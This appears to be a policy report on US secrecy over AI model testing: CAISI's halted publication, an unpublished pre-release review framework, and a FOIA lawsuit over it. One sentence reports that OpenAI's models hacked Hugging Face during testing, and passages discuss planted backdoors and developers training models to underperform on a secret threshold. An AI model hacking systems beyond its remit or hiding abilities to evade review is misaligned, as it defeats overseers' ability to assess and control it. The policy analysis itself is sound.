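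CAISI appears to have published no further model evaluations by December 5. This is weak evidence that the halt is back in force, because CAISI has never published often. By that date, 135 days had passed since the first version of its Kimi K3 report, but 140 days passed between its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro, when no halt was in place. The lack of reports on American models is even weaker evidence, because CAISI's last report devoted to one came out in December 2024, about a year and a half before the halt. An outsider who watched only the published reports might not have noticed the halt.

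### The case for closed results

The administration has not publicly defended the halt, but there is a serious case for keeping test results closed. The most direct argument is that published results could help attackers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks in which it worked as an agent to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. Someone planning an attack could learn from this which model to download and how to present the request, and Z.ai can't fix the copies people already have. Attackers can't test an unreleased American model themselves, so they might first learn of its weaknesses from a government report. A foreign intelligence service might also use the results to decide whose weights to steal.

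Results can also reveal what agencies know. Part of CAISI's job is to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model. If it reports finding none in a model that has one, whoever planted it learns that American testers can't detect it. If CAISI finds the backdoor and explains how it did so, the next one will be harder to find. As with the nuclear questions, the choice of tasks can reveal what officials worry about and which threats they have missed.

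Publishing results could also make developers less cooperative. They take part voluntarily, and CAISI depends on them for versions of models that nobody else can get. A developer that turns off its filters and talks openly about known weaknesses gives the government information that competitors and litigants would want. If publication led to embarrassing headlines, the developer could send a more restricted model next time, send it later, or stop sending models. The public would then get more reports, but they would be based on worse tests, and officials might lose their best chance to have a problem fixed before release.

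How much these arguments justify depends on what CAISI would publish. Attackers can test an open-weight model themselves, so the GLM-5.2 report mostly saved them time. Publishing results is much more dangerous when they cover an unreleased model or a gap in the safeguards that the developer has not yet closed. Results about a gap that the developer has since closed would help attackers far less.

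The argument about candour fits CAISI's record better, since it would explain why the unit publishes reports on Chinese developers but not on the American ones that cooperate with it. But some publicity is evidently compatible with cooperation. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic listed vulnerabilities found by UK AISI, though none found by CAISI, in documents that accompanied their models. The developers chose what to include in those documents, and they might be less comfortable with a government report they did not control.

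### The case for publication

Supporters of publication want what The Standing calls a "shared, independent baseline" for comparing models. Developers choose the conditions under which they test their own models, and those conditions can affect the scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Z.ai had placed its model roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. But GLM-5.2 did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote itself, so that the model could not have seen the answers in training. A business with only Z.ai's figures would have had no reason to doubt them.

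Publication also lets outsiders challenge the government's own judgements. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared this with an independent index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which showed a roughly constant gap. The two use different tests, so the comparison doesn't prove CAISI wrong, but it gives readers a reason to be cautious about CAISI's claim that the gap is widening. If CAISI had sent its conclusion only to officials, they might have based policy on it without hearing the objection.

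Smaller discrepancies also appear. For example, GLM-5.2 scored about 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report with UK AISI, released six days later. A difference in setup could easily explain this, and it changes none of the main conclusions. But it suggests that a three-point gap between two models in separate reports is weak evidence that one is better. Readers could work this out only because both figures were public.

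Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could alter or mute the unit's findings to please the technology industry, particularly now that its staff informally report to the White House. The AP compared the unit's tests to car safety tests, in which the government crashes cars and shares the data. The comparison has limits, because a crash rating doesn't help anyone cause a crash, while detailed AI test results might help someone misuse a model. But unless the results are published, the public can't tell whether officials have softened them.

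Publishing some results doesn't solve this problem if the selection looks political. The Decoder wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", and publishing reports only on foreign competitors invites that suspicion even if every figure is correct. A few reports on American models, including unflattering ones, would probably do more for CAISI's credibility than many more on Chinese models.

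### Delays, summaries and private tests

Much of the dispute concerns full and immediate publication, and CAISI has already tried some alternatives. It held the GLM-5.2 report for nine days after completing the assessment. A longer delay could give an American developer time to repair its safeguards, much as security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw before telling the public. A delay works well for filters, which a developer can update, but badly for dangerous abilities, which remain in the model, and for open-weight models, whose copies nobody can recall.

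Delay also makes results less useful to people choosing a model. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released on June 16. By the time the report came out, Moonshot AI had announced Kimi K3, which later beat GLM-5.2 in the joint tests. A report six months late would be nearly useless to buyers as a shared baseline, but outsiders could still use it to hold the government accountable by checking whether it had judged a model correctly.

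Another option is to publish summaries. The joint report's text mostly gives American results as averages, without naming the models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Readers learn how far AI has come without learning which American model to misuse. But they can't hold any particular developer responsible, and an independent tester has no named result to check.

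CAISI also publishes scores from tests whose questions it keeps private, including one with 30 malicious cyber requests. Outsiders can't repeat such a test, but they can criticise the method if CAISI describes it. According to CAISI's description, for instance, its private biology test measured whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was accurate. A model that confidently gave wrong instructions would look dangerous.

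CAISI has not tried the middle course, perhaps the safest, of publishing a register of completed tests. It could add each model after its release and state how long the testers had, which safeguards were off, and whether the developer changed anything as a result. The register would contain no findings for an attacker to use. Developers would have to agree to it, because it would reveal something about their cooperation. It would also need a fixed rule for inclusion, because if CAISI could leave out awkward cases, readers would start to draw conclusions from every missing entry.

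The agencies have accepted a version of this principle for developers. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the last of the ten practices from October is for companies to share details of AI incidents with the public "where appropriate" and as early as feasible. The NSA, one of the government's most secretive agencies, helped write that advice. The phrase "where appropriate" gives companies wide discretion to say nothing, but a similar commitment from CAISI about its own tests would still be more than it has offered so far.

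## The unpublished US framework for reviewing models before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order required officials to write a framework for how developers may submit models for federal review before release. Officials finished the framework by August 1 but did not publish it. What outsiders know about its contents comes mostly from people who heard officials describe it on August 4.

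### The order

Section 3(a) directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a separate body from CAISI) to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials. The section names several of these officials, none of them from the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI and has only a consulting role in the work as a whole.

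The text describes the process as "classified". The threshold is classified too, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A developer therefore can't look up whether its new model is covered.

This is one of the problems that the voluntary framework in section 3(b) is meant to solve. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The two can also together choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

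The 30 days come before the model's release to these trusted partners. Press accounts often describe them as the 30 days before public release, as *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) does. But the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else. If they had it for another month, the government would be two months ahead of the public. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for the review, but industry representatives objected that this would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

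Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that the president could not lawfully create one without relying on a statute, which the order does not do. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, so critics doubt that developers feel free to decline a review.

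The order does not specify what officials should do if a test result alarms them. Its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, not help with biological or nuclear weapons. The order also does not require anyone to publish the framework.

### GOLD EAGLE

Section 2(d) of the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with other agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that participants don't duplicate each other's work, checks that the flaws are real, and helps decide which to repair first. The White House announced it as GOLD EAGLE on July 14, twelve days after the deadline. Participation is voluntary, and the clearinghouse is separate from the review of frontier models, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

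In its announcement, the White House did not say which open-source organisations and infrastructure companies were taking part, which agency would run daily operations, or how it would protect sensitive data (SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026)). In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first.

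In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a software tool, also called GOLD EAGLE. It collects reports of flaws, removes duplicates, and passes those that qualify to CISA's existing disclosure system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Outsiders can learn something about GOLD EAGLE without a leak, because researchers who report flaws will find out whether anyone responds, and software companies will notice whether the reports they receive are any good. The framework has no comparable group of outside users.

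### The meetings of August 4

On August 3, a White House official told Axios that the framework had been complete by the deadline. An official also confirmed this to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day, White House staff briefed selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

The official who spoke to Axios did not claim that the framework was classified, and said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but officials chose to withhold the framework and could release it at any time without declassifying anything.

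CBS News reported in September that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review under the framework, or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its new Astra model, and called the process "productive". His statement is good evidence that OpenAI took part, though it comes from only one of the parties. "Productive" could describe a review that found nothing or one that found a serious flaw, which OpenAI then fixed.

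### What leaked

Within two days of the meetings, several outlets had published accounts from unnamed sources. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cited three people for the decision not to publish. Semafor credited Axios with the story but also spoke to people familiar with the meeting, who said officials had told the companies directly that the framework would not be published. A second Axios article, *Inside Trump's AI framework*, described the contents. More details appeared in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026), on the conservative news site The Daily Signal, and in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune newsletter.

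| Claim | Who reported it | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| The White House will not publish the framework | Axios, Semafor, Mitchell, Forlini | It remained unpublished months later |
| It covers only closed models, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | Axios | Mitchell's sources agree that open models are exempt for now |
| It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk" | Axios, Nolan | Some attendees told Mitchell that companies got little guidance |
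| Developers should submit models that are nearly ready for release | Axios | Nolan repeats it as "reportedly" |
| Several offices share the review | Axios | Nolan repeats it |
| Secure storage, access logs and limits on employees' access | Axios | Later accounts cite Axios |
| Officials would hold a public event about the framework in August | Semafor | Forlini heard that attendees had floated a future event |

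The exclusion of open models is probably the most important detail. The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. If the leak is right, officials narrowed the order's scope when they wrote the framework, and left out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. Mitchell's sources said officials were considering adding open models later. Semafor relayed a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from American developers, which is consistent with both accounts.

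The complaint about undefined terms may reflect secrecy rather than a missing definition. Under the order, a classified threshold determines which models are covered. Officials could give only a general description to people without clearances, who might reasonably report that no clear definition existed. Alternatively, the officials may not have settled on a definition.

Accounts conflict over what the large developers knew beforehand. According to Fortune (2026), Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft, and Politico reported that they had submitted edits in late July. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, published hours before the briefing, cited people who said that those companies and Meta had yet to see the framework's details. Both accounts could be true if the companies had seen a draft but not the final text,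 or if Semafor's sources didn't know what their colleagues had done. This matters because critics object to the largest companies helping to write rules that their competitors couldn't see.

Accounts of who attended also differ. Forlini's sources mentioned "a variety of smaller companies", while Nolan's source said that only a handful of firms were present when officials discussed the framework. The White House held more than one meeting that day, so the sources may have attended different ones.

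Retelling introduced further errors. Axios wrote that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models", but did not specify whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, but wrote only that it "seems to suggest" this. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) then reported as fact that AI company employees would face limits.

The limits and logs may instead apply to federal employees. This reading is at least as likely, because the order asks for protections against "insider risk" where it describes the government's access to models. A rule for company staff would matter far more, because it would restrict how developers use their own unreleased models. Such use was a pressing concern in August, since OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during testing. Anyone with access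 to the framework could probably tell quickly which reading is correct.

The Blaze also reported that the framework itself was classified, which contradicts the official quoted by Axios. A reader who saw only The Blaze's report would wrongly conclude that the framework had to be declassified before it could be released.

### Counting the sources

The six reports by Axios, Semafor, Mitchell, Forlini and Nolan cite at least a dozen sources in total, if each plural means at least two people. But the same person could have talked to several reporters, so there may be as few as three different sources, the number Axios counted in its first article.

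A second report can add much more evidence if it comes from an independent source than if it comes from the same person. Suppose an outsider thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and a source would report it 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. One report raises the probability to about 86%. A second report from an equally reliable, independent source raises it to about 97%, but one from the same person leaves it at 86%.

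Small differences between reports help to show whether they rely on separate sources. Mitchell reported that officials might add open models, which the Axios article does not mention, so she probably had her own source or at least asked a different question. Repeated wording suggests a shared source. Axios and Politico both quoted a White House official as saying that the administration was engaging with "many more" companies than the three largest developers. They probably spoke to the same official or received the same statement, so the two quotes count as one source.

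Even if the attendees were independent of one another, they had all heard the same officials. Their agreement is therefore strong evidence of what officials told the companies, but weaker evidence of what the framework contains. If officials simplified a provision, every honest account would contain the same error. None of these outlets published the document, although Axios's claim that it "explicitly" leaves released open models unrestricted suggests that a source had read at least part of it.

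Attendees also choose what to pass on. The leaks concern matters that affect the companies' business, such as which models the framework covers and when to submit them. They include no benchmark questions, threshold or list of trusted partners. Leaking classified test details would be much riskier for attendees than describing an unclassified meeting to a reporter, and many of them probably never learned those details.

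The decision not to publish the framework is now the best-supported claim. It no longer depends on Axios's sources, because the framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* for the legal site Lawfare. The exemption for open models is likely, since several accounts agree on it and none contradicts it, but the only evidence for the limits on employees is one ambiguous sentence.

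### Reasons to keep the rules secret

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was withholding the framework. According to Mitchell, its defenders have cited national security and said the document is still changing.

One security argument for keeping the threshold secret is that developers could game it if they knew it. Suppose the framework covered any model that solved at least 30 of 50 hacking tasks. A developer could train a model to fail a few of them, release it as uncovered, and restore the missing abilities in an update. Published questions could also end up in training data by accident, which would make later scores meaningless.

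This is a good reason to hide the questions, but a weaker reason to hide the threshold in a voluntary system, because a developer that wants to avoid review can just decline to submit its model. Gaming the threshold makes sense only if declining would hurt the developer. The administration insists that the framework is voluntary, and the more voluntary it is in practice, the less this argument supports keeping the threshold secret.

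The second argument is that knowing how to attack computer systems has strategic value. A commentary in Semafor argued that the real purpose of the reviews is to give the government a head start on what is coming, which could help with both offence and defence. Test questions could reveal what agencies know, and a published list of trusted partners might show a rival which systems are getting protection first. But this argument, too, applies mainly to the tests and the partners, since a rival would learn little about hacking from the confidentiality terms or from a rule about who can appeal a decision.

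The same commentary suggested there may be little to hide. Nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and the commentary compared the reviews to the early days of aviation, when safety rules took decades to develop. That fits the complaints about a lack of guidance. Officials might hesitate to publish an immature document, but immaturity is usually a reason to ask for comments, as NIST does with its draft guidance.

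### What secret rules cost

Companies outside the briefing had to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. According to Semafor, some in the industry worried that these companies would not opt in because they knew too little. A small developer would hand over its most valuable asset without knowing who could use it or how long the review would delay its release. It could presumably ask the government for the terms, and Axios reported that participating companies would get them. But by then it would be too late to object to the draft, a chance the three largest developers apparently had.

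The effect on competition is less clear. Nolan reports a fear among smaller and open-source developers that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. She also notes that the exemption could help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Both could happen, since a bank might choose a reviewed model for its security systems while a start-up chooses an open one because it arrives sooner.

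Early access is valuable, so the choice of trusted partners could become a way to reward friends. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank the Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical in which the administration gives the Republican National Committee an advanced model before an election but denies it to the Democrats. No evidence suggests that this has happened, but the paper argues that the public might never find out if it did. Under the order, developers help select the partners, and an excluded developer or partner could complain, but only if it knew about the decision.

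On August 3, before that month's briefing, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, in an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). They warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off American ones. Their letter was mainly about restrictions the government had already imposed. CyberScoop quotes their argument that the executive must keep Congress informed when it uses powers that Congress delegated to it. This argument applies less directly to the framework, because the order identifies no delegated power as its basis.

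Courts are in an even weaker position. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that agrees to delay a model has officially done so voluntarily, so it may have no government decision to challenge. Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block a permit system without a statute behind it. But a company would first have to sue and prove that a nominally voluntary process was compulsory, perhaps without access to the document that describes it.

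### The September letter and later disclosures

Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on September 9 to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was signed by groups that seldom agree, including Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. The groups argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needs to see it while writing its own AI laws.

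They accepted that the government might withhold parts of the framework for confidentiality or national security, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, took a similar view, telling Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

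Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes that officials keep the hacking tests classified but publish a rough screen, based on computing power or general ability, that tells developers whether to expect a review. The screen would flag some harmless models, and a developer could still design a model to fall just below the threshold. But it would help excluded firms plan, and Congress could ask whether officials had applied it evenly.

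The government released 132 pages of records later in September, after the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued under FOIA. The records revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In early October, two Democratic senators were still asking officials about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). A week later, Conner's open questions included whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would directly affect UK AISI.

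The White House has been more open about a separate agreement with some of the same companies. On December 3, it published deadlines for an AI accord signed by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by January 31, 2027. Those commitments contain no test questions or threat information, so publishing them carried little security risk. Publishing much of the framework, such as its rules on confidentiality and on who conducts a review, would probably carry little risk too.

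## The freedom-of-information lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that works against authoritarian government in the United States, requested the framework on August 7, 2026, six days after the deadline for finishing it. When no records came, it sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The leaks had mostly covered what officials told companies on one day in August. In the lawsuit, the government produced a list of documents that covers almost three months of contact with AI developers, but withheld every document on it.

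### From request to refusal

Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Sean Cairncross heads; the White House science office; the Treasury; and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the text of the framework and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. It also asked what law authorised each programme and which companies were involved.

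FOIA gives agencies 20 business days to respond to a request and ten calendar days to decide whether it deserves faster treatment. Only the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) addressed the request within ten days, replying that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". ONCD had 144 overdue requests in the spring quarter (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026), but it processed 110 requests that quarter and received only 13. At that pace, it could have cleared the backlog in about four months.

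Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an early court order, requiring the agencies to produce by September 30 everything they could not lawfully withhold. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argued that the records would soon lose their value. New models were going through the review, and California was about to vote on its own AI standards. State senator Josh Becker testified that the legislature "cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". Congress also had to decide whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which GOLD EAGLE relies on and which shields companies from liability when they share information about threats.

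In a joint report to the court on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. It dropped its request for lists of the participating companies.

On October 30, ONCD replied on behalf of all four agencies that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. The Information reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The fullest account of the reply is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which describes the letter and index that Protect Democracy posted online. *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026) gives the same totals, but both accounts rely on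 the same letter, so the matching figures only make a copying error less likely. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government could lawfully withhold the records.

### The exemptions

FOIA's nine exemptions permit agencies to withhold records but do not require them to, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). If an exemption covers only part of a record, the agency must release whatever else it can reasonably separate. Since 2016, an agency may withhold exempt material only if it foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. ONCD relied on four of the nine exemptions.

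Exemption 1 covers information the government has classified to protect national security. The statute requires the information to be "in fact properly classified" under the president's rules on secrecy, so an official's marking is not enough. ONCD wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret. ONCD withheld the records under this exemption, citing the 2015 law that Congress was considering whether to renew. Protect Democracy had argued that Congress needed the records to make that decision.

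Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else, such as a company's list of customers.

Exemption 5 protects communications within or between agencies that the government would not have to give an opponent in an ordinary lawsuit. ONCD invoked three of the exemption's privileges. The deliberative process privilege covers advice and drafts that precede a decision, attorney-client privilege covers confidential legal advice, and the presidential communications privilege covers advice to the president and the president's closest aides.

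Agencies sometimes refuse even to confirm that records exist, which lawyers call a Glomar response. An agency can give this reply only if the existence of the records is itself exempt information. The FBI gave it to the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which asked in 2023 about payments to social media companies. The group objects in *NCLA Urges D.C. Court to End FBI’s Stonewalling over Payments* (2026) that the FBI has publicly acknowledged for years that it reimburses such companies for the cost of answering legal demands.

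Outsiders know about most of the records only because ONCD produced an index. It would not have produced one if it had given a Glomar response, which neither confirms nor denies that records exist.

### What the index shows

People who request records can't easily argue about documents they have never seen. Since the 1973 case *Vaughn v. Rosen*, courts have therefore had agencies describe each document they withhold and give the reason. ONCD's Vaughn index contains the following:

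| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The first entry confirms that a written framework exists and supports the White House's claim that officials finished it by August 1. Until then, that claim had come from unnamed officials. The index is better evidence, because government lawyers may have to defend it before a judge. The framework is only seven pages long, which fits industry complaints that it gave companies little guidance.

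The most informative entry is the 28 messages, all emails except for one letter from the Commerce Department. ONCD describes them as identifying trusted partners cleared for access to a covered model before its release. They span 84 days, an average of one every three days. So the government was in continuing contact with AI labs about who could use unreleased models, and it had a role in those decisions, since officials would not have needed to tell the labs which partners were cleared if the labs had chosen them alone.

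The dates also show that officials were clearing partners before they had finished writing the framework's rules for doing so. The first message went out five weeks before July 31, while the government was still restricting two Anthropic models. Either officials were already treating some models as covered, or ONCD applied the term "covered model" to them afterwards.

The last message is dated September 17, two days after the parties narrowed the request. That may be when the agencies stopped searching, so the date isn't evidence that contact ended then. The average doesn't establish a steady pace either, since officials could have sent most of the messages in a few bursts around new releases.

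The 28 records are weak evidence of how many companies took part. ONCD's plural "AI labs" suggests at least two, but one lab could have received 27 of the messages. A single email could also have gone to several labs. Two entries in the index share a page number, which could be a numbering mistake or mean they belong to the same email thread. If other entries also come from shared threads, the 28 records reflect fewer than 28 separate decisions.

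The number of partners is just as uncertain. Arthur Rothrock, who runs a legal software company that uses Anthropic's models, testified that the approved organisations "reportedly" number around 100. Forty-six pages could list 100 different names or repeat the same ten many times. The description doesn't show how many models were involved either.

Outsiders also can't tell how much influence the government had over the choice. ONCD stated that the trusted partners are "derived from" confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. This suggests that labs proposed customers and officials approved some or all of them. The more names officials rejected, the more control they had over who could use the models. Measuring this would require comparing the lists the labs submitted with the lists the government approved, but the index describes only the messages that went back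 to the labs.

### What is missing from the index

Some gaps in the index result from the narrowed request. For example, Protect Democracy had stopped asking for a list of participating developers, so its absence from the index is not evidence that the government doesn't keep one.

The lack of any GOLD EAGLE terms is more significant, because the narrowed request did cover terms given to companies. If the four agencies searched and found none, companies may have joined without written terms. But the search could have missed a document, or another agency could hold it. The Department of Homeland Security, which helped launch GOLD EAGLE, is not a defendant.

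The index also lists only one record on legal authority, the draft order from May 24. ONCD describes it as including a discussion of authorities with the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law. Trump signed the final order nine days after the draft's date. The agencies apparently found no later document explaining the legal basis for the framework or GOLD EAGLE. This is some evidence that officials never wrote a separate legal justification. That would fit the framework's voluntary status, since a purely voluntary programme needs less legal authority. But the evidence is limited because the Justice Department is not a defendant either and could hold its own legal opinion.

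### Whether the framework is properly classified

The June order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) treats the White House official's August 3 remark to Axios about not broadcasting unclassified things as an admission that the framework is not classified, and states that the group does not want classified information. Less than three months later, ONCD claimed Exemption 1 for the whole framework.

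The official's remark is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the official was unnamed and spoke about unclassified "things" in general. Still, it would have been an odd answer to a question about a classified document, since "it's classified" would have been simpler and more persuasive. The meetings of August 4 also suggest that the framework was not classified. Several people who heard it described soon talked to reporters, which would have been a serious legal risk if they had known it was classified.

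Officials could also have classified the framework later. President Obama's 2009 order on classification, Executive Order 13526, allows officials to classify a document even after someone has requested it under FOIA. The agency head or another senior official must take part in or direct the decision, and officials must consider each document individually. The order forbids classification to prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of information that does not need protection. If officials classified the framework after August 7, a judge would want to know who did it and what had changed since the meetings with companies.

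TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports the White House's position that parts of the evaluation process need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. If the framework quotes the classified threshold, for example, Exemption 1 could properly cover that passage. Withholding all seven pages would be much harder to justify, since some of what the framework must cover, such as the review period of up to 30 days, is already public in the order.

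The claim is also hard to reconcile with how officials sent the 28 messages. Under the 2009 order, information is top secret if its disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage", and secret if it could cause "serious damage". ONCD's phrase, "grave damage", matches neither exactly but is closer to the wording for top secret. Officials could send information at that level only to cleared employees over secure systems. If the messages went to ordinary company inboxes, either officials mishandled secrets or the messages were not classified at the time. Unlike outsiders, the labs know which it was.

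### Whether the 2015 law applies

The 2015 law exempts from FOIA the "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government, such as a description of a software flaw or of a method for blocking an attack. The framework doesn't seem to qualify, because the government wrote it and it sets out a procedure for reviewing models. The trusted-partner messages fit the exemption slightly better, since they draw on information from companies, but a list of customers doesn't describe a threat or a defence.

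Exemptions 1 and 3 sometimes depend on the same question. The Justice Department's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarises a ruling in which both depended on whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. The claims about the framework depend on different questions, because Exemption 1 concerns the harm disclosure could cause, while the 2015 law mainly concerns what the information is and who supplied it.

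This separation helps the government, which needs only one valid exemption to withhold a passage. To obtain a passage of the framework, Protect Democracy has to defeat all three exemption claims. If it had an even chance of defeating each one, and the outcomes were independent, it would succeed only one time in eight.

### Whether privilege covers a document shown to companies

The deliberative process privilege protects advice that comes before a decision. In *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the privilege does not protect an agency's "working law", the rules the agency applies. The White House told reporters in August that the framework was complete, and OpenAI has submitted a model for review. On those facts, the framework looks like working law.

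Agencies revise rules all the time, and a rule already in use doesn't become a draft because officials may change it later. The same would be true of the framework if the government replied that it is still revising it, as some of the framework's defenders have argued.

The government's contact with companies raises a separate problem, because Exemption 5 covers only communications within or between agencies. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to documents that Indian tribes had exchanged with the government, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests in a dispute over water. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft of the framework and sent joint feedback. The companies wanted to keep running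 A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. Their feedback looks much more like negotiation than disinterested advice.

*Klamath* does not settle the matter, because officials wrote the framework themselves and may only have shown it to the companies. A court would then have to decide whether showing it gave up the privilege. Protect Democracy's position would be strongest if officials had let the companies keep copies.

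The presidential communications privilege is the government's strongest claim under Exemption 5, because it can cover final documents as well as drafts and protect them in full. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* reports that courts have treated it as harder to overcome than other privileges. In autumn 2026, a federal judge rejected the government's deliberative process and attorney-client claims over a legal memo on military strikes against boats, but was still considering the presidential claim.

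Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, filed a separate FOIA request for the framework. He told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the other agencies "do not have executive privilege" and that final agency decisions are "textbook public records". His first point is too broad, since an agency can withhold records that would reveal confidential advice to the president. His second point is stronger, because the framework tells companies how to submit models, which is not advice to the president. In 2013, a federal judge in Washington rejected a claim of executive privilege and ordered the release of a presidential directive on global development, which President Obama had circulated widely within the government as policy for agencies to follow.

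The government can much more easily justify withholding the draft executive order. The draft came before a decision the president made personally, and it apparently includes legal advice. To get it released, Protect Democracy would probably need evidence that the government later adopted that advice as its official justification. Although the framework and the draft have the same number of pages and both fall under Exemption 5, a judge could easily order the release of only one of them.

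### Whether the partners' names are business secrets

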